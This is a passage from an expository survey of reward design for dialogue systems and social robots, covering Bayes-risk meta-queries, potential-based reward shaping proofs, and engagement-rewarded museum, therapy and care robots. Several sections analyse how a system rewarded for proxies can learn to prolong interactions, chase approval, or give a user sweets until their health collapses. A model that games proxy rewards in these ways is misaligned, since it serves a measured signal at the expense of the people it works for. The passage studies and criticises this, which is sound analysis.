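The hypothetical questions worked with four possible sets of preferences, but with 48 the combined problem became too large for standard methods. Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, therefore had the system draw a sample of complete user models, each with its own vocabulary, error rates and rewards. Fifteen were enough for the wheelchair. The system finds the best policy for each model, then calculates how much it could lose by taking each action:

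$$BR(a) = \sum_i w_i \big[\, Q_i(b_i,a) - Q_i(b_i,a_i^*) \,\big]$$

BR stands for Bayes risk. The weight wᵢ is the probability of model i, and bᵢ is the belief about the destination under that model. Qᵢ is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the best policy, and aᵢ* is the best action under model i. The Bayes risk is zero if an action is best under every model, and negative otherwise.

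Suppose two models of the user are equally likely. In the first, the user dislikes questions, so driving off is worth 90 points and confirming is worth 60. In the second, the user hates wrong trips, so driving off is worth 40 and confirming is worth 88. The risk of driving off is 0.5 × (40 − 88) = −24, and the risk of confirming is 0.5 × (60 − 90) = −15. If asking the user what to do has a penalty of 5, the system should ask, because even confirming, the safer action, has an expected loss of 15. But if the user in the first model minded questions only slightly, so that confirming was worth 88 there too, the risk of confirming would be −1 and the system would confirm.

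*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a similar principle to agents that infer a reward function from demonstrations. In its grid-world example, one kind of terrain is unavoidable from all the squares on the right, so the agent has no reason to ask for more demonstrations there. An earlier method could not account for this because it considered only uncertainty about actions.

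In the 2008 version, meta-actions are called meta-queries. They concern the present situation, and their wording shows how sure the system is. The wheelchair might say "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and ask whether to go. If it is less sure, it says that the user might want this. A cautious user can say yes in the first case and no in the second. After each no, the system suggests its next-best action until the user agrees.

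The system then gives more weight to models whose best action matches the user's answer. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, allow a 30% chance that the right model will not match, because the planning is approximate and people sometimes give bad advice. If two models are equally likely and only one matches, their probabilities become 70% and 30%.

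Four people tried the wheelchair's dialogue system for 20 to 25 minutes each. It completed all 57 dialogues without trying to drive anyone to the wrong place. The system used meta-queries in 79% of the dialogues in the first half of the interactions and 48% in the second half. It used them in 22 of the 29 dialogues in which someone asked for a place for the first time, 11 of the 15 second requests, and 2 of the 8 third requests. The drop between the second and third requests was statistically significant, but Doshi and Roy consider the trials too small for strong conclusions. The test had no comparison system, so it cannot show how many mistakes the questions prevented.

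### Replacing counts with rules

Counting is slow when the system must learn each combination of situation and response separately. Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, tried to speed it up by giving the system some general rules. The user talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot that moved around and carried objects on request. Under one rule, if the robot asks whether the user wants X when they want something else, the user will say no with some probability, which the robot has to learn. Because the rule applies to every X, each such exchange provides evidence about all the others.

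The version with rules had 14 parameters to learn, compared with 228 for the version with separate counts. Lison recorded about 50 minutes of eight people talking to a robot controlled by a human operator, and built a simulated user from the recordings. Across 100 simulations, both versions received more reward as they learned, but the version with rules learned much faster. Most of its parameters settled after a few dialogues, which might be quick enough to learn from real people, although Lison had not yet tried that.

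This robot adapted only its model of how users behave. The rewards were the same for everyone, at 6 points for a correct action and −6 for a wrong one, so the robot could not learn that a particular user was more tolerant of mistakes.

### Feedback as evidence

In the Cambridge system, a caller's "yes" earned points, so a policy scored higher if it got more callers to say yes. The wheelchair uses a "yes" to a meta-query to help estimate what the user wants, and then tries to maximise the reward under that estimate. The "yes" itself earns nothing and each question has a penalty, so asking questions only to get agreement would lower the system's reward.

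Bayes' rule also prevents the system from planning to move its estimate in a convenient direction. Suppose the system assigns a 50% probability to the user being harsh and 50% to the user being forgiving. With the 30% error allowance, one answer to a question would raise the probability of "harsh" to 70%, and the other would lower it to 30%. Both answers are equally likely under the system's current estimate, so the average is still 50%. The system can expect to learn something from the question, but it can't expect the answer to shift its estimate towards "forgiving".

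The version that asked for numbers is less clearly protected. It also treats each number as evidence, but it then maximises the numbers it predicts the user will enter. If someone enters high numbers out of politeness, the system will learn to repeat whatever they were being polite about. By contrast, a system that uses meta-queries can learn the rewards without anyone specifying their values, as Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) point out in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*.

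All of this depends on a reasonable model of how users speak and answer. In a master's thesis, Doshi (2007) notes that a system choosing from a fixed list of user models cannot find the right one if the list does not include it. More evidence may only make the system more confident in the wrong model.

The wheelchair's treatment of language was similarly limited. It ignored grammar, so it counted "the elevator by the information desk" as evidence for both places. In the first user test, 23% of the keywords in requests for the information desk were misleading in this way. The average reward for those requests fell from 39.0 without learning to −35.8 with it, although a single very bad dialogue accounts for the drop.

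The model also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. Someone who accepts extra questions on a quiet afternoon may not want them when late for an appointment, but the system has to fit one set of rewards to both reactions. It never discounts old word counts either. If the user moves office, the old room stays associated with "my office" unless the user goes back there and calls it something else.

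Users who changed destination partway through a conversation caused a different error. The system assigned only a 5% probability to such a change, so it usually treated everything the user had said as referring to the final destination. It therefore underestimated how reliable the user's words were and became slightly too cautious.

People's answers about their own preferences can also be poor evidence of what they want. In one of the 2007 conversations, the wheelchair asked whether it should list options when it did not know where to go, and the user said yes. It suggested someone else's office, and the user asked for Nick's. When it suggested Nick's office, the user said "No, I mean yes", which it could not interpret. It then suggested a desk, the group meeting and the coffee machine before returning to Nick's office. The system was following the user's stated preference, but the user had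 agreed to a list before hearing what it would be like.

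## Robots that learn from attention and approval

The wheelchair learned what its user wanted by asking. A robot with a camera can also learn from implicit feedback, such as a smile or a glance at the door. Designers can add such a social signal to the reward for completing a task, as a hint that helps the robot learn faster, or they can make it the goal, so that the robot tries to get as much of it as possible. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise separates methods that add to a reward from methods that replace it. The choice matters most when the robot misreads people. A misread smile only slows the robot's learning if designers add the hint in the right way, but it can change what the robot ends up doing if smiles are the goal.

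### Approval as a hint

Ferreira and Lefèvre (2013), in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, tried the hint on a tourist-information system much like the Cambridge guide. The task reward was again 20 points for success, minus one for every turn. To this they added a reward based on a score ψ (psi) for how well the conversation seems to be going for the user, from −1 to 1 in steps of a half:

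$$R_{\text{social}} = \gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)$$

Here sₜ is the state at turn t, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The system receives a reward when the user becomes more pleased, and almost none while the user stays pleased.

In one of the paper's examples, a caller wants a bar that serves beer, and the score is 0.5 when the caller confirms this to the system. The system then says there is no such bar in the east of town but recommends one near the castle. The score rises to 1, so the extra reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the score stayed at 1 for another turn, the extra reward would be −0.05.

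Ferreira and Lefèvre simulated the callers in this study and calculated their reactions from facts such as how many details the system had understood, how long the dialogue had lasted and whether the caller had to contradict the system. The score was therefore close to a measure of progress on the task, and real people's facial expressions are a much less reliable guide to that progress.

With this idealised signal, the system needed about 100 dialogues to reach the level it otherwise reached after 200. Negative reactions alone helped slightly and positive ones alone hurt slightly, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In a harder test, the system misunderstood 20% of what callers said and received the wrong final verdict on 10% of dialogues. After 400 training dialogues, it succeeded 91.1% of the time without the social signal and 93.4% with it. The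 advantage shrank to about half a percentage point when the researchers reversed 30% of the reactions. With half of them reversed, success fell to 89.3%.

### Why a hint can leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a reward of this form does not change which policy is best. The proof is short. In a dialogue of T turns, the first turn adds γψ(s₁) − ψ(s₀) to the total reward. The second turn, discounted once, adds γ²ψ(s₂) − γψ(s₁), so the two terms with ψ(s₁) cancel. The same happens to every other score in the middle of the dialogue, and the sum collapses like a telescope:

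$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\psi(s_T) - \psi(s_0)$$

If the designers set the score to zero once a dialogue has ended, only −ψ(s₀) is left. This amount is the same for every policy because the system has not yet done anything at the start, so a policy with a higher expected task reward than another still has a higher total.

The argument also works from any later state. The extra reward changes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, to

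$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \psi(s)$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

For example, suppose the score starts at 0, rises to 0.5 and then to 1, and returns to 0 when the dialogue ends. The three extra rewards are 0.475, 0.45 and −1. After discounting, they are 0.475, 0.4275 and −0.9025, so the penalty at the end exactly cancels the two earlier rewards.

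*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the last score must be zero in any task of finite length. Ferreira and Lefèvre multiplied the social reward by 4 in their experiments. At that weight, if the caller's final expression counted, a six-turn dialogue that ended with a score of 1 would earn almost six points more than one that ended with −1. A system could then spend several extra turns trying to make the caller look happy at the end.

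Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that the extra reward has the same effect on learning as changing the starting estimates for the actions. Good estimates speed up learning, and bad ones slow it because the system has to unlearn them. This fits the 2013 results, in which random reactions slowed learning but the system still approached a good policy. The proof concerns the best possible policy, whereas the experiments compared systems after a few hundred dialogues, when a head start could still make a difference.

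If the designers instead added the score itself on every turn, a happy caller would earn the system one point per turn. That would cancel the penalty for taking another turn, so the system would have little reason to finish. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward that doesn't have their form may change the best policy, unless the designers know more about the task.

### Does a user's score meet the condition?

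The proof assumes that the score depends only on the state, but real users don't necessarily score the state. *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning* (Riou, Jabaian and colleagues, 2021) describes a later French system whose trainer could rate each turn, with the rating applied to "the last response only". Two replies might lead to the same state and still get different ratings.

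Suppose a caller asks for a phone number, and the system can give it plainly or with a joke. Either way the caller gets the number, so the system records the same state afterwards. The caller scores the joke 1 and the plain reply 0. Within one dialogue the scores still cancel, because the system loses on the next turn what it gained from the joke. But systems of this kind learn by estimating a single value for each state. Both replies lead to the same state, so they share the later deduction, while only the joke gets the gain. As a result, the system values the joke 0.95 points above the plain reply. It would tell the joke even if that lowered the chance of earning the 20 points by nearly five percentage points.

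Including the joke in the state would solve this. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to scores that depend on all the states visited so far. But with a more detailed state, the system needs more dialogues to learn. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee also holds when a score drifts over time, perhaps because the user is getting tired.

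Scores for the system's next action are harder to handle. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that each action then loses a different amount, so the system has to add each action's score back before comparing them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that a well-known method for turning any advice into a safe hint was flawed, because it protects only the first action, and later ones can be worse than without the advice.

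A user's per-turn score is strictly a hint only if the system's state includes whatever the user was reacting to. Otherwise, the score partly defines the system's goal.

### Training with real people

Riou and colleagues built their system for a neuroscience experiment in which people discuss a picture with a robot. One picture shows an upside-down red apple with eyes, and the user and the system try to work out its intended message. A dialogue counted as successful if they mentioned at least two features of the picture and the system gave its opinion on the message, within a minute and without a major breakdown.

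Experts in dialogue systems trained it by talking to it. They could score each reply from −1 to 1, and the system turned the scores into extra rewards with the 2013 formula. Thirteen people, most of them new to the system, then tested four versions:

| Version | Training dialogues | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 29% |
| Learned to interpret words, with a handwritten policy | 80 | 70% |
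| Learned interpretation and policy separately | 140 | 89% |
| Learned both with a single algorithm | 140 | 65% |

The comparison between 70% and 89% suggests that a learned policy can beat a handwritten one after very little training, although the better version also had more practice interpreting words. Every version that learned its policy also received turn scores, so the test cannot establish Riou and colleagues' conclusion that the scores helped.

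The trainers also used the scores differently. They said they instinctively preferred to penalise wrong replies, but some deliberately praised good ones so that the system would keep them. The trainer of the most successful version gave almost no positive scores, while the trainer of the single-algorithm version gave more positive scores than negative. The same reply could therefore earn a different score depending on the trainer's teaching style, which the state did not include.

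Ferreira and Lefèvre (2015) proposed in *Reinforcement-learning based dialogue system for human–robot interactions with socially-inspired rewards* that designers give such hints early in training, and that ordinary users' reactions could later help fit the policy to different kinds of user. A true hint can help a system discover sooner that a certain user needs extra confirmations to complete the task, but the proof implies that it cannot make the system give confirmations to someone who merely likes them. The best policy still depends only on the task reward, so a robot meant to follow people's tastes needs a reward that includes them.

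### A museum guide rewarded for attention

Lindsey is a wheeled robot that gives tours of the archaeology gallery at The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England. Visitors choose one of four tours on its touchscreen, each with five or six stops, and can walk away at any time. In one 103-day period, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours, and visitors completed only about 18% of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) tried to improve on this in *Learning on the Job* by rewarding the robot for visitors' engagement, with no separate reward for a completed tour.

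Engagement here means the score from 0 to 1 that a neural network gives the robot's camera image about once a second. The score is high when a visitor is looking at the robot's screen and low when the visitor is looking elsewhere. The software averages the scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and classes the result as low, medium or high. The reward is then a random number from the bottom, middle or top third of the scale, so the average rewards for the three classes are about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83.

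Del Duchetto and Hanheide point out that a longer tour tends to earn the robot more, because every action earns something. Suppose each stop involves two actions, walking there and describing it. A visitor who is highly engaged during the introduction and the first two stops, then leaves, earns the robot about 4.2 points over five actions. A visitor who shows medium engagement through the introduction and all five stops earns it 5.5 points. The reward therefore favours keeping a moderately engaged visitor to the end over highly engaging one who leaves early. A chatbot rewarded for every further message would have a similar incentive to prolong the conversation.

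Lindsey had previously visited the exhibits in a fixed order and let visitors decide whether to hear more about each one. The learning version chose the order and decided when to give a longer description. It based these choices on the tour, the exhibits already visited, its previous action and the visitor's engagement during that action.

The learning algorithm, upper-confidence-bound value iteration, counts what has followed each action in past tours. Before every new tour it calculates

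$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + b(s,a) + E\big[V(s')\big]$$

and chooses the permitted action with the highest value. The last term is the expected value of the state that follows. The bonus b encourages the robot to try actions it has little experience of. With ten steps of a tour left, the bonus is 1.5 points for an action that the robot has tried once and about 0.1 for one it has tried 100 times. If the action turns out badly, the bonus fades and the robot moves on to something else. This suits a museum, where each trial uses up a real visit. The robot also started with data from thousands of its earlier tours.

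### Longer tours and lower engagement

Lindsey learned in this way for eight weeks from December 2021. Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than they had with the fixed version, and the rate of completed tours rose by more than 30%. Del Duchetto and Hanheide then brought back the fixed version for two weeks, and both figures returned to about their old levels. This makes it less likely that the gains came from visitors becoming more patient after the pandemic closures.

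However, average detected engagement was lower during the learning period than before or after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have made the network less accurate. Masks could explain why engagement was lower than in 2019, but they could explain why it was lower than in the final two weeks only if fewer visitors were wearing them by then.

The choice of reward may also explain this. The robot was maximising the total over a tour, and a total can rise while the average falls. Six actions at an average of 0.6 earn 3.6 points, whereas eight at 0.5 earn 4. Visitors who were losing interest had also often left the fixed tours early. If the new policy led some of them to stay, their low scores would have lowered the average.

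The study therefore shows that a robot can learn to keep people on a tour. It didn't measure how much visitors enjoyed the tour or remembered from it, so we don't know if the extra exhibits were worth their time. Some may have stayed out of interest, and others because they felt awkward walking away while the robot was talking.

Lindsey's personalisation was also limited. It did not recognise returning visitors or learn individual tastes, but used one policy for everyone, which responded to the engagement it had just detected. For example, it gave longer descriptions more often near the start, and later in the tour only when engagement was medium or high. A visitor who was looking at the exhibit but wanted to hear more could no longer choose to.

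### A memory game with two rewards

Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, combined engagement with a measure of how well the user was doing. They hope to use their system with autistic children, but have so far tested it only with adults. A small robot called QTrobot reads out three, five or seven emotion words, such as "happy" and "angry", and the player repeats the sequence by tapping pictures on a tablet. After each of the ten sequences, the robot either chooses the length of the next one, or keeps the length the same and says something encouraging or challenging.

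Twenty students and staff members played the game to provide data for modelling players. A classifier estimated their engagement from head position, facial movements and gaze, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers sorted the players into a more engaged group of 11 and a less engaged group of nine, which were about equally good at the game. They used Gaussian processes to predict success and engagement for each group, and the robot then practised on players simulated from these predictions.

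The basic game score was 1, 2 or 3 points for a correct sequence, depending on its length, and −1 for a mistake. Stolarz and colleagues compared three rewards, which were this score, engagement multiplied by 3, and the sum of the two. For the more engaged group, all three rewards led to similar engagement, and adding engagement to the game score did not improve game performance. For the less engaged group, the combined reward helped the robot find a suitable difficulty sooner and led to higher engagement than the game score alone. Engagement alone produced the worst game performance, so it is a poor substitute for measuring memory when the aim is to train it.

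The combined reward still had a side effect, as the robot learned to choose five words almost every time. Most players could manage five but struggled with seven. Stolarz and colleagues feared that players would get bored, so they raised the points for longer sequences:

| Points for 3, 5 and 7 words | Weight of engagement | Situations in which the robot prefers 7 words (more / less engaged group) | Success needed at 7 words |
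|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 / 1 | 68% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 6 / 2 | 64% |
| 1, 4, 9 | 8 | 14 / 7 | 45% |

The last column shows how often the player must succeed at seven words to make them worth choosing, which explains why the last version behaved so differently. This simple calculation assumes that the player gets five words right 90% of the time, and it ignores engagement and later sequences. Doubling the points barely changes the required success rate, because five words also earn more, but squaring the points lowers it a great deal. The harder game did not necessarily bring higher scores or engagement, however, and Stolarz and colleagues preferred the doubled points.

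Unlike Lindsey, QTrobot could not increase its reward by prolonging the interaction, because each session had ten sequences and low engagement lowered the reward. Engagement was part of the reward but not of the state. The robot could therefore learn which lengths and comments usually held a group's attention, but it could not detect when a particular player had just lost interest and respond.

### Players who closed their eyes

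Some players closed their eyes to concentrate while the robot read out the words, and the classifier labelled them as disengaged. Its training data came from people acting engaged or disengaged, for instance by putting their head on the table or turning away, and nobody had acted out listening with closed eyes. Sitting too far from the robot could also produce a negative score, even for a player looking straight at it. Stolarz and colleagues note that this is one reason some "disengaged" players did better than engaged ones.

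With the doubled points and an engagement weight of 5, the error can be large enough that the robot gains more from a failure with eye contact than from a success without it. A player who closes their eyes and repeats five words correctly could earn the robot as little as 4 − 5 = −1, while a player who stares at the robot and gets the words wrong could earn it −1 + 5 = 4.

The misreading can also affect personalisation before the robot starts learning, because the researchers used engagement to sort the players into groups. The policy for the less engaged group picked easier sequences, so a player who shut their eyes because they were taking the game seriously could get an easier game.

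These errors were part of the goal, so more practice with the same classifier would only have fitted the robot's behaviour to them more closely. If the signal had been a strict hint, the errors would have cancelled out by the end of the game.

### A supervisor who corrects the robot

Stolarz and colleagues also tried a version in which a supervisor could overrule the robot. The robot announced its next action, and if the supervisor disagreed, it carried out the supervisor's choice instead. It then updated its estimate for that action using the game score and engagement that followed.

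By design, the supervisor's approval did not count as a reward. In an earlier system where it did, a supervisor who mistakenly let a bad action through also rewarded the robot for it. Another advantage of direct control in therapy is that the robot does not have to try an unsuitable action on a patient to learn that it is unsuitable.

The simulated supervisor was the best policy from the earlier training. When the supervisor made no mistakes, the robot performed about as well as that policy from the start. When 10% or 20% of the supervisor's choices were random, the robot continued to need corrections, and for the more engaged group this need could grow over time. The simulation tests how well the robot copies a supervisor, but it cannot show that a therapist would choose better actions than the policy.

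A supervisor controls what the robot does during training, but the reward determines what the robot learns. Simulated players in the less engaged group had an average engagement of about −0.4. Giving engagement a weight of 5 therefore takes an average of about 2 points off the reward for each sequence, so a correct answer to three words earns roughly nothing. Stolarz and colleagues found that too high a weight could teach the robot to avoid the actions the supervisor had chosen, and they reduced the weight to 3 in these simulations.

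Six adults then played against three versions of the robot, without knowing which was which. One version picked lengths at random, one used a policy trained on the simulated players, and one learned from a researcher's corrections over three sessions before playing a fourth without help. The simulation-trained robot mostly chose a length of five words. With the robot that had learned from corrections, every player scored higher in the fourth session than in the first, though two improved only slightly. Players also gave this robot the highest average ratings for being interactive and for helping them do their best.

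Stolarz and colleagues rightly call this a feasibility test. Players had four sessions with the corrected robot and only one with each of the others, so they may have improved through practice or got used to that robot. The number of corrections had not clearly fallen by the third session, which suggests the robot still had a lot to learn.

### Feedback beyond the immediate reaction

According to Akalin and Loutfi, most reinforcement learning studies train and test in simulation because social interaction and the real world are complex. Social robotics researchers have recently been looking for feedback that real users can give easily and that carries more information than a glance.

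*Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that robots which learn from immediate reactions miss people's long-term preferences. It proposes borrowing methods from the systems that recommend films or products, which learn a person's preferences over time. *StARS* (2026) points out that many robots get only occasional judgements, which people give after the event. It fills in the gaps for each user with patterns shared across other users and situations. This needs much less feedback from each person, but someone with unusual habits, such as listening with closed eyes, may be the hardest to predict from other people.

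Language models let users give more detailed feedback. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4 writes the code for the gestures a robot makes while it talks. The researchers ran a five-round online study and fine-tuned the model four times, each time on new feedback. They relied on people's judgements because a robot that does better on technical measures does not necessarily seem more intelligent or pleasant to its users.

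*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) uses a language model to turn comments from people with paralysis into rules for an assistive robot. One comment reads "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe". A camera might have recorded only a frown, without showing whether the person objected to the robot's speed, its position or the task. The model writes a default setting, exceptions to it and a reason for each exception. Under one rule, the robot normally keeps a medium distance but stays further back when it approaches from the user's side, because the user feels uncomfortable when it enters their personal space. The model can still misinterpret a comment, but the user or a therapist can read the rule and correct it before the robot moves.

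## A care robot rewarded for changing its user's state

A smile or a glance shows how someone feels about a robot at one moment. But a robot that lives with an older person can also affect their health, and something that makes them smile, such as a third bar of chocolate, may be bad for them. *αPOMDP* (Martins, Al Tair and colleagues, 2018) therefore rewards a robot for its effect on the user's overall state. Designers decide how good each state is. The robot earns points when the user moves to a better state and loses them when the user moves to a worse one, and it has to learn how its actions affect its particular user.

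The robot, GrowMu, comes from a European project on care for older people. It can remind its user about medicines and events, suggest exercise and call for help, according to *Grown-ups with supportive robots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

### Three ways to score an improvement

In the full version, the state has five parts: the user's satisfaction, the user's health, the robot's volume, its distance from the user, and the time of day. Each part has three levels, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. The robot has eight actions, including asking a question, moving 15 cm closer, speaking more softly, and giving the user food or candy.

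The designers give each state s a value V(s). The robot estimates the probability of each next state s′ by counting what has followed each action. The basic reward, State Value Reward (SVR), is the expected change in value:

$$R_{\text{SVR}}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Suppose a question has a 70% chance of moving the user to a state worth 10 points more, and a 30% chance of moving them to one worth 10 points less. The question's reward is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

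With this reward alone, the robot may settle on the first action that works fairly well and never try the others. A second version, ISVR, adds a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes:

$$R_{\text{ISVR}} = R_{\text{SVR}} + H, \qquad H = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 P(s' \mid s,a)$$

H is the entropy of the outcome, measured in bits. It is 0 if the robot is sure what will happen, 1 if two outcomes are equally likely, and higher if more than two are. The question in the example has an entropy of about 0.88, so its reward rises to 4.88.

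The third version, MSVR, is for designers with several goals, such as happiness and health. Each goal k has its own value function Vₖ and a weight wₖ:

$$R_{\text{MSVR}} = \sum_k w_k \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V_k(s') - V_k(s)\big] + H$$

Martins and colleagues describe V as the value of a state from the user's perspective, but the robot never asks the user about V or adjusts it, so it personalises only its model of how the user reacts. Doshi and Roy's wheelchair also learned its user's rewards. GrowMu would treat two people the same way if they reacted alike, even if one cared most about staying healthy and the other would rather have the chocolate.

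### What the improvements add up to

A robot with a contented user cannot earn anything more from SVR, so it might seem to have no reason to keep the user contented. It does have one if the discount factor γ is below 1. To see why, we can split the change in value into two parts:

$$V(s') - V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s') + \big[\gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the shaping reward that Ferreira and Lefèvre used as a hint. It leaves the order of all policies unchanged, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The other part is simply the value of the next state, multiplied by 1 − γ. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the order either, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes. If the interaction has no fixed end, the total is

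$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = -V(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,V(s_t)$$

Because the robot cannot change the starting state s₀, SVR with discounting ranks policies exactly as a reward for V itself would. The robot should get the user into a good state soon and keep them there, because it loses points for any decline.

Suppose the user starts in a state worth 10 and the robot can bring them to one worth 30. If γ is 0.9, doing so at once earns 20 points, while waiting five steps first earns 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 12. Upsetting a contented user and then cheering them up loses the robot 2 points (−20 + 0.9 × 20 = −2). If the designers rewarded improvements but did not deduct points for declines, the same sequence would earn 18.

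Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the total reward over T steps is V(s_T) − V(s₀), so for a given starting state only the final state matters. A robot could leave someone miserable all week, cheer them up on the last evening, and receive as much reward as one that kept them happy throughout.

Martins and colleagues name reward shaping as the basis for SVR, but SVR serves a different purpose. In the tourist-information system, the shaping reward was added to the 20 points for finishing the task. GrowMu has no separate task, so the change in value is the whole goal. If the designers had used the exact shaping formula, with γ in front of V(s′), every policy would have had the same expected total reward, and the robot would have had no basis for choosing between them.

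### Sweets or exercise

Martins and colleagues point out that chocolate could make a user happier but harm their health, while exercise does the reverse. In a companion paper, AlTair, Martins and colleagues (2018), in *αPOMDP*, turned this into a small problem with four levels of satisfaction and four of health. The robot can give the user sweets, encourage exercise or do nothing. The value of a state is

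$$V = 2 \times \text{satisfaction} + \text{health}$$

Suppose sweets raise satisfaction by one level and lower health by one, and exercise does the opposite. If satisfaction has a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1, sweets earn 2 − 1 = 1 point and exercise earns −1, so the robot gives the user sweets. Exercise earns more if health has a larger weight than satisfaction.

The effect over several steps is more drastic. The next table shows the states that the robot can reach if the user starts with satisfaction at 2 and health at 3:

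| Satisfaction | Health | V with weights 2 and 1 | V with weights 1 and 1 | V with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

With the weights AlTair and colleagues chose, the robot hands out sweets until the user's health reaches its lowest level. With the weights reversed, it prescribes exercise until the user is thoroughly dissatisfied. With equal weights, all of these states are equally good under the reward. No pair of weights makes a compromise the single best choice, because giving up one level of health always gains the same amount of satisfaction, however little health is left.

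Designers can avoid this by dropping the linear formula, since V can be any table of numbers. If they subtract three points from V in every state where health is at its lowest level, the top row falls to 6 under the original weights. The robot then stops after one sweet, with satisfaction at 3 and health at 2.

This calculation assumes that the robot knows what sweets do. But the harm may appear weeks later, and the robot attributes every change to its latest action. The calculation also assumes that nothing else affects the user. If someone's grandchildren visit just after the robot has raised its volume, the robot concludes that this person likes loud speech. Even the time of day counts as something that only the robot's actions can change.

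AlTair and colleagues did not test whether the robot would find a sensible balance. Their simulation assigned the effects of each action at random for every simulated user, so the action labels made no difference to the results; "sweets" could improve someone's health and "exercise" could worsen it. The robot also received the user's true state at every step, so it never had to estimate how satisfied or healthy someone was.

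### How well the robot did in simulation

The main simulations by Martins and colleagues also used randomly generated users. Most had nine states and three actions. For each user, the program gave every state a random value and chose one random outcome for each action in each state. The robot had 100 steps, and the researchers repeated each condition 1,000 times. They measured how long the user spent in the three most valuable states and how uncertain the robot's predictions were at the end. With nine states, the maximum uncertainty is about 3.2 bits.

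They also varied how often the robot calculated a new policy from what it had learned. The table gives results for one of their two planning programs, and the other produced very similar figures.

| Reward | New policy | Time in the top three states | Final uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | Every step | 59% | 2.4 |
| SVR | Every 20 steps | 51% | 2.4 |
| ISVR | Every step | 71% | 0.7 |
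| ISVR | Every 20 steps | 35% | 1.3 |
| MSVR | Every step | 57% | 0.4 |
| MSVR | Every 20 steps | 35% | 1.3 |

Since the values were random, a robot that ignored them would have spent an average of 33% of its time in the top three states. With SVR, the robot did much better but did not learn most of the user's reactions. SVR's results also varied more than ISVR's, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points compared with 20, as we would expect if some robots quickly found a good routine while others got stuck in a poor one.

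The bonus made the robot explore, and this helped when it got a new policy at every step. With a new policy every 20 steps, ISVR was barely better than chance and much worse than SVR. A likely reason is that the bonus went out of date. The user always reacted in the same way, so one try was enough to learn an action's outcome, but the robot kept favouring the action for up to 20 steps.

Martins and colleagues conclude that ISVR performed better than SVR on every measure, but this holds only for the robots that replanned at every step. The limit matters in practice because replanning every 20 steps took roughly a tenth of the computing time. AlTair and colleagues found a milder drawback for SVR in their 16-state version. The robot learned most of the user's reactions in about 30 steps when it replanned constantly, but took around 100 steps to reach the same level of uncertainty when it made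 a new policy every 20 steps.

The paper also reports that ISVR increased the total reward 6.3 times, from 15 to 96. The two totals are not comparable, because only ISVR's includes the bonus. The difference is 81 points over 100 steps, or about 0.8 per step. The bonus can add as much as 3.2 per step, so it could account for the entire increase even if the user were no better off.

The full version has 243 states and eight actions, so the robot must learn 1,944 combinations of state and action. After 1,000 steps, its average uncertainty was still above 7 bits, out of a maximum of 7.9, so it had learned very little about how the user would react. Lison's robot needed far fewer observations because it had general rules, whereas GrowMu learns each combination separately.

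### When the user is unpredictable

Each simulated user always reacted the same way to the same action in the same state. The robot's predictions were therefore uncertain only because it lacked experience, and the uncertainty disappeared as it gained more. Real people are less consistent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and never goes away. The ISVR bonus treats both kinds of uncertainty the same.

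Suppose the user's satisfaction is measured on a scale from 1 to 3, and V is 10 times that number. A question always leaves the user at 3, while a joke is equally likely to leave them at 1, 2 or 3, whatever their mood beforehand. The entropy of the outcome is therefore 0 for a question and 1.58 bits for a joke, and the joke's entropy stays the same even after the robot has told a thousand of them.

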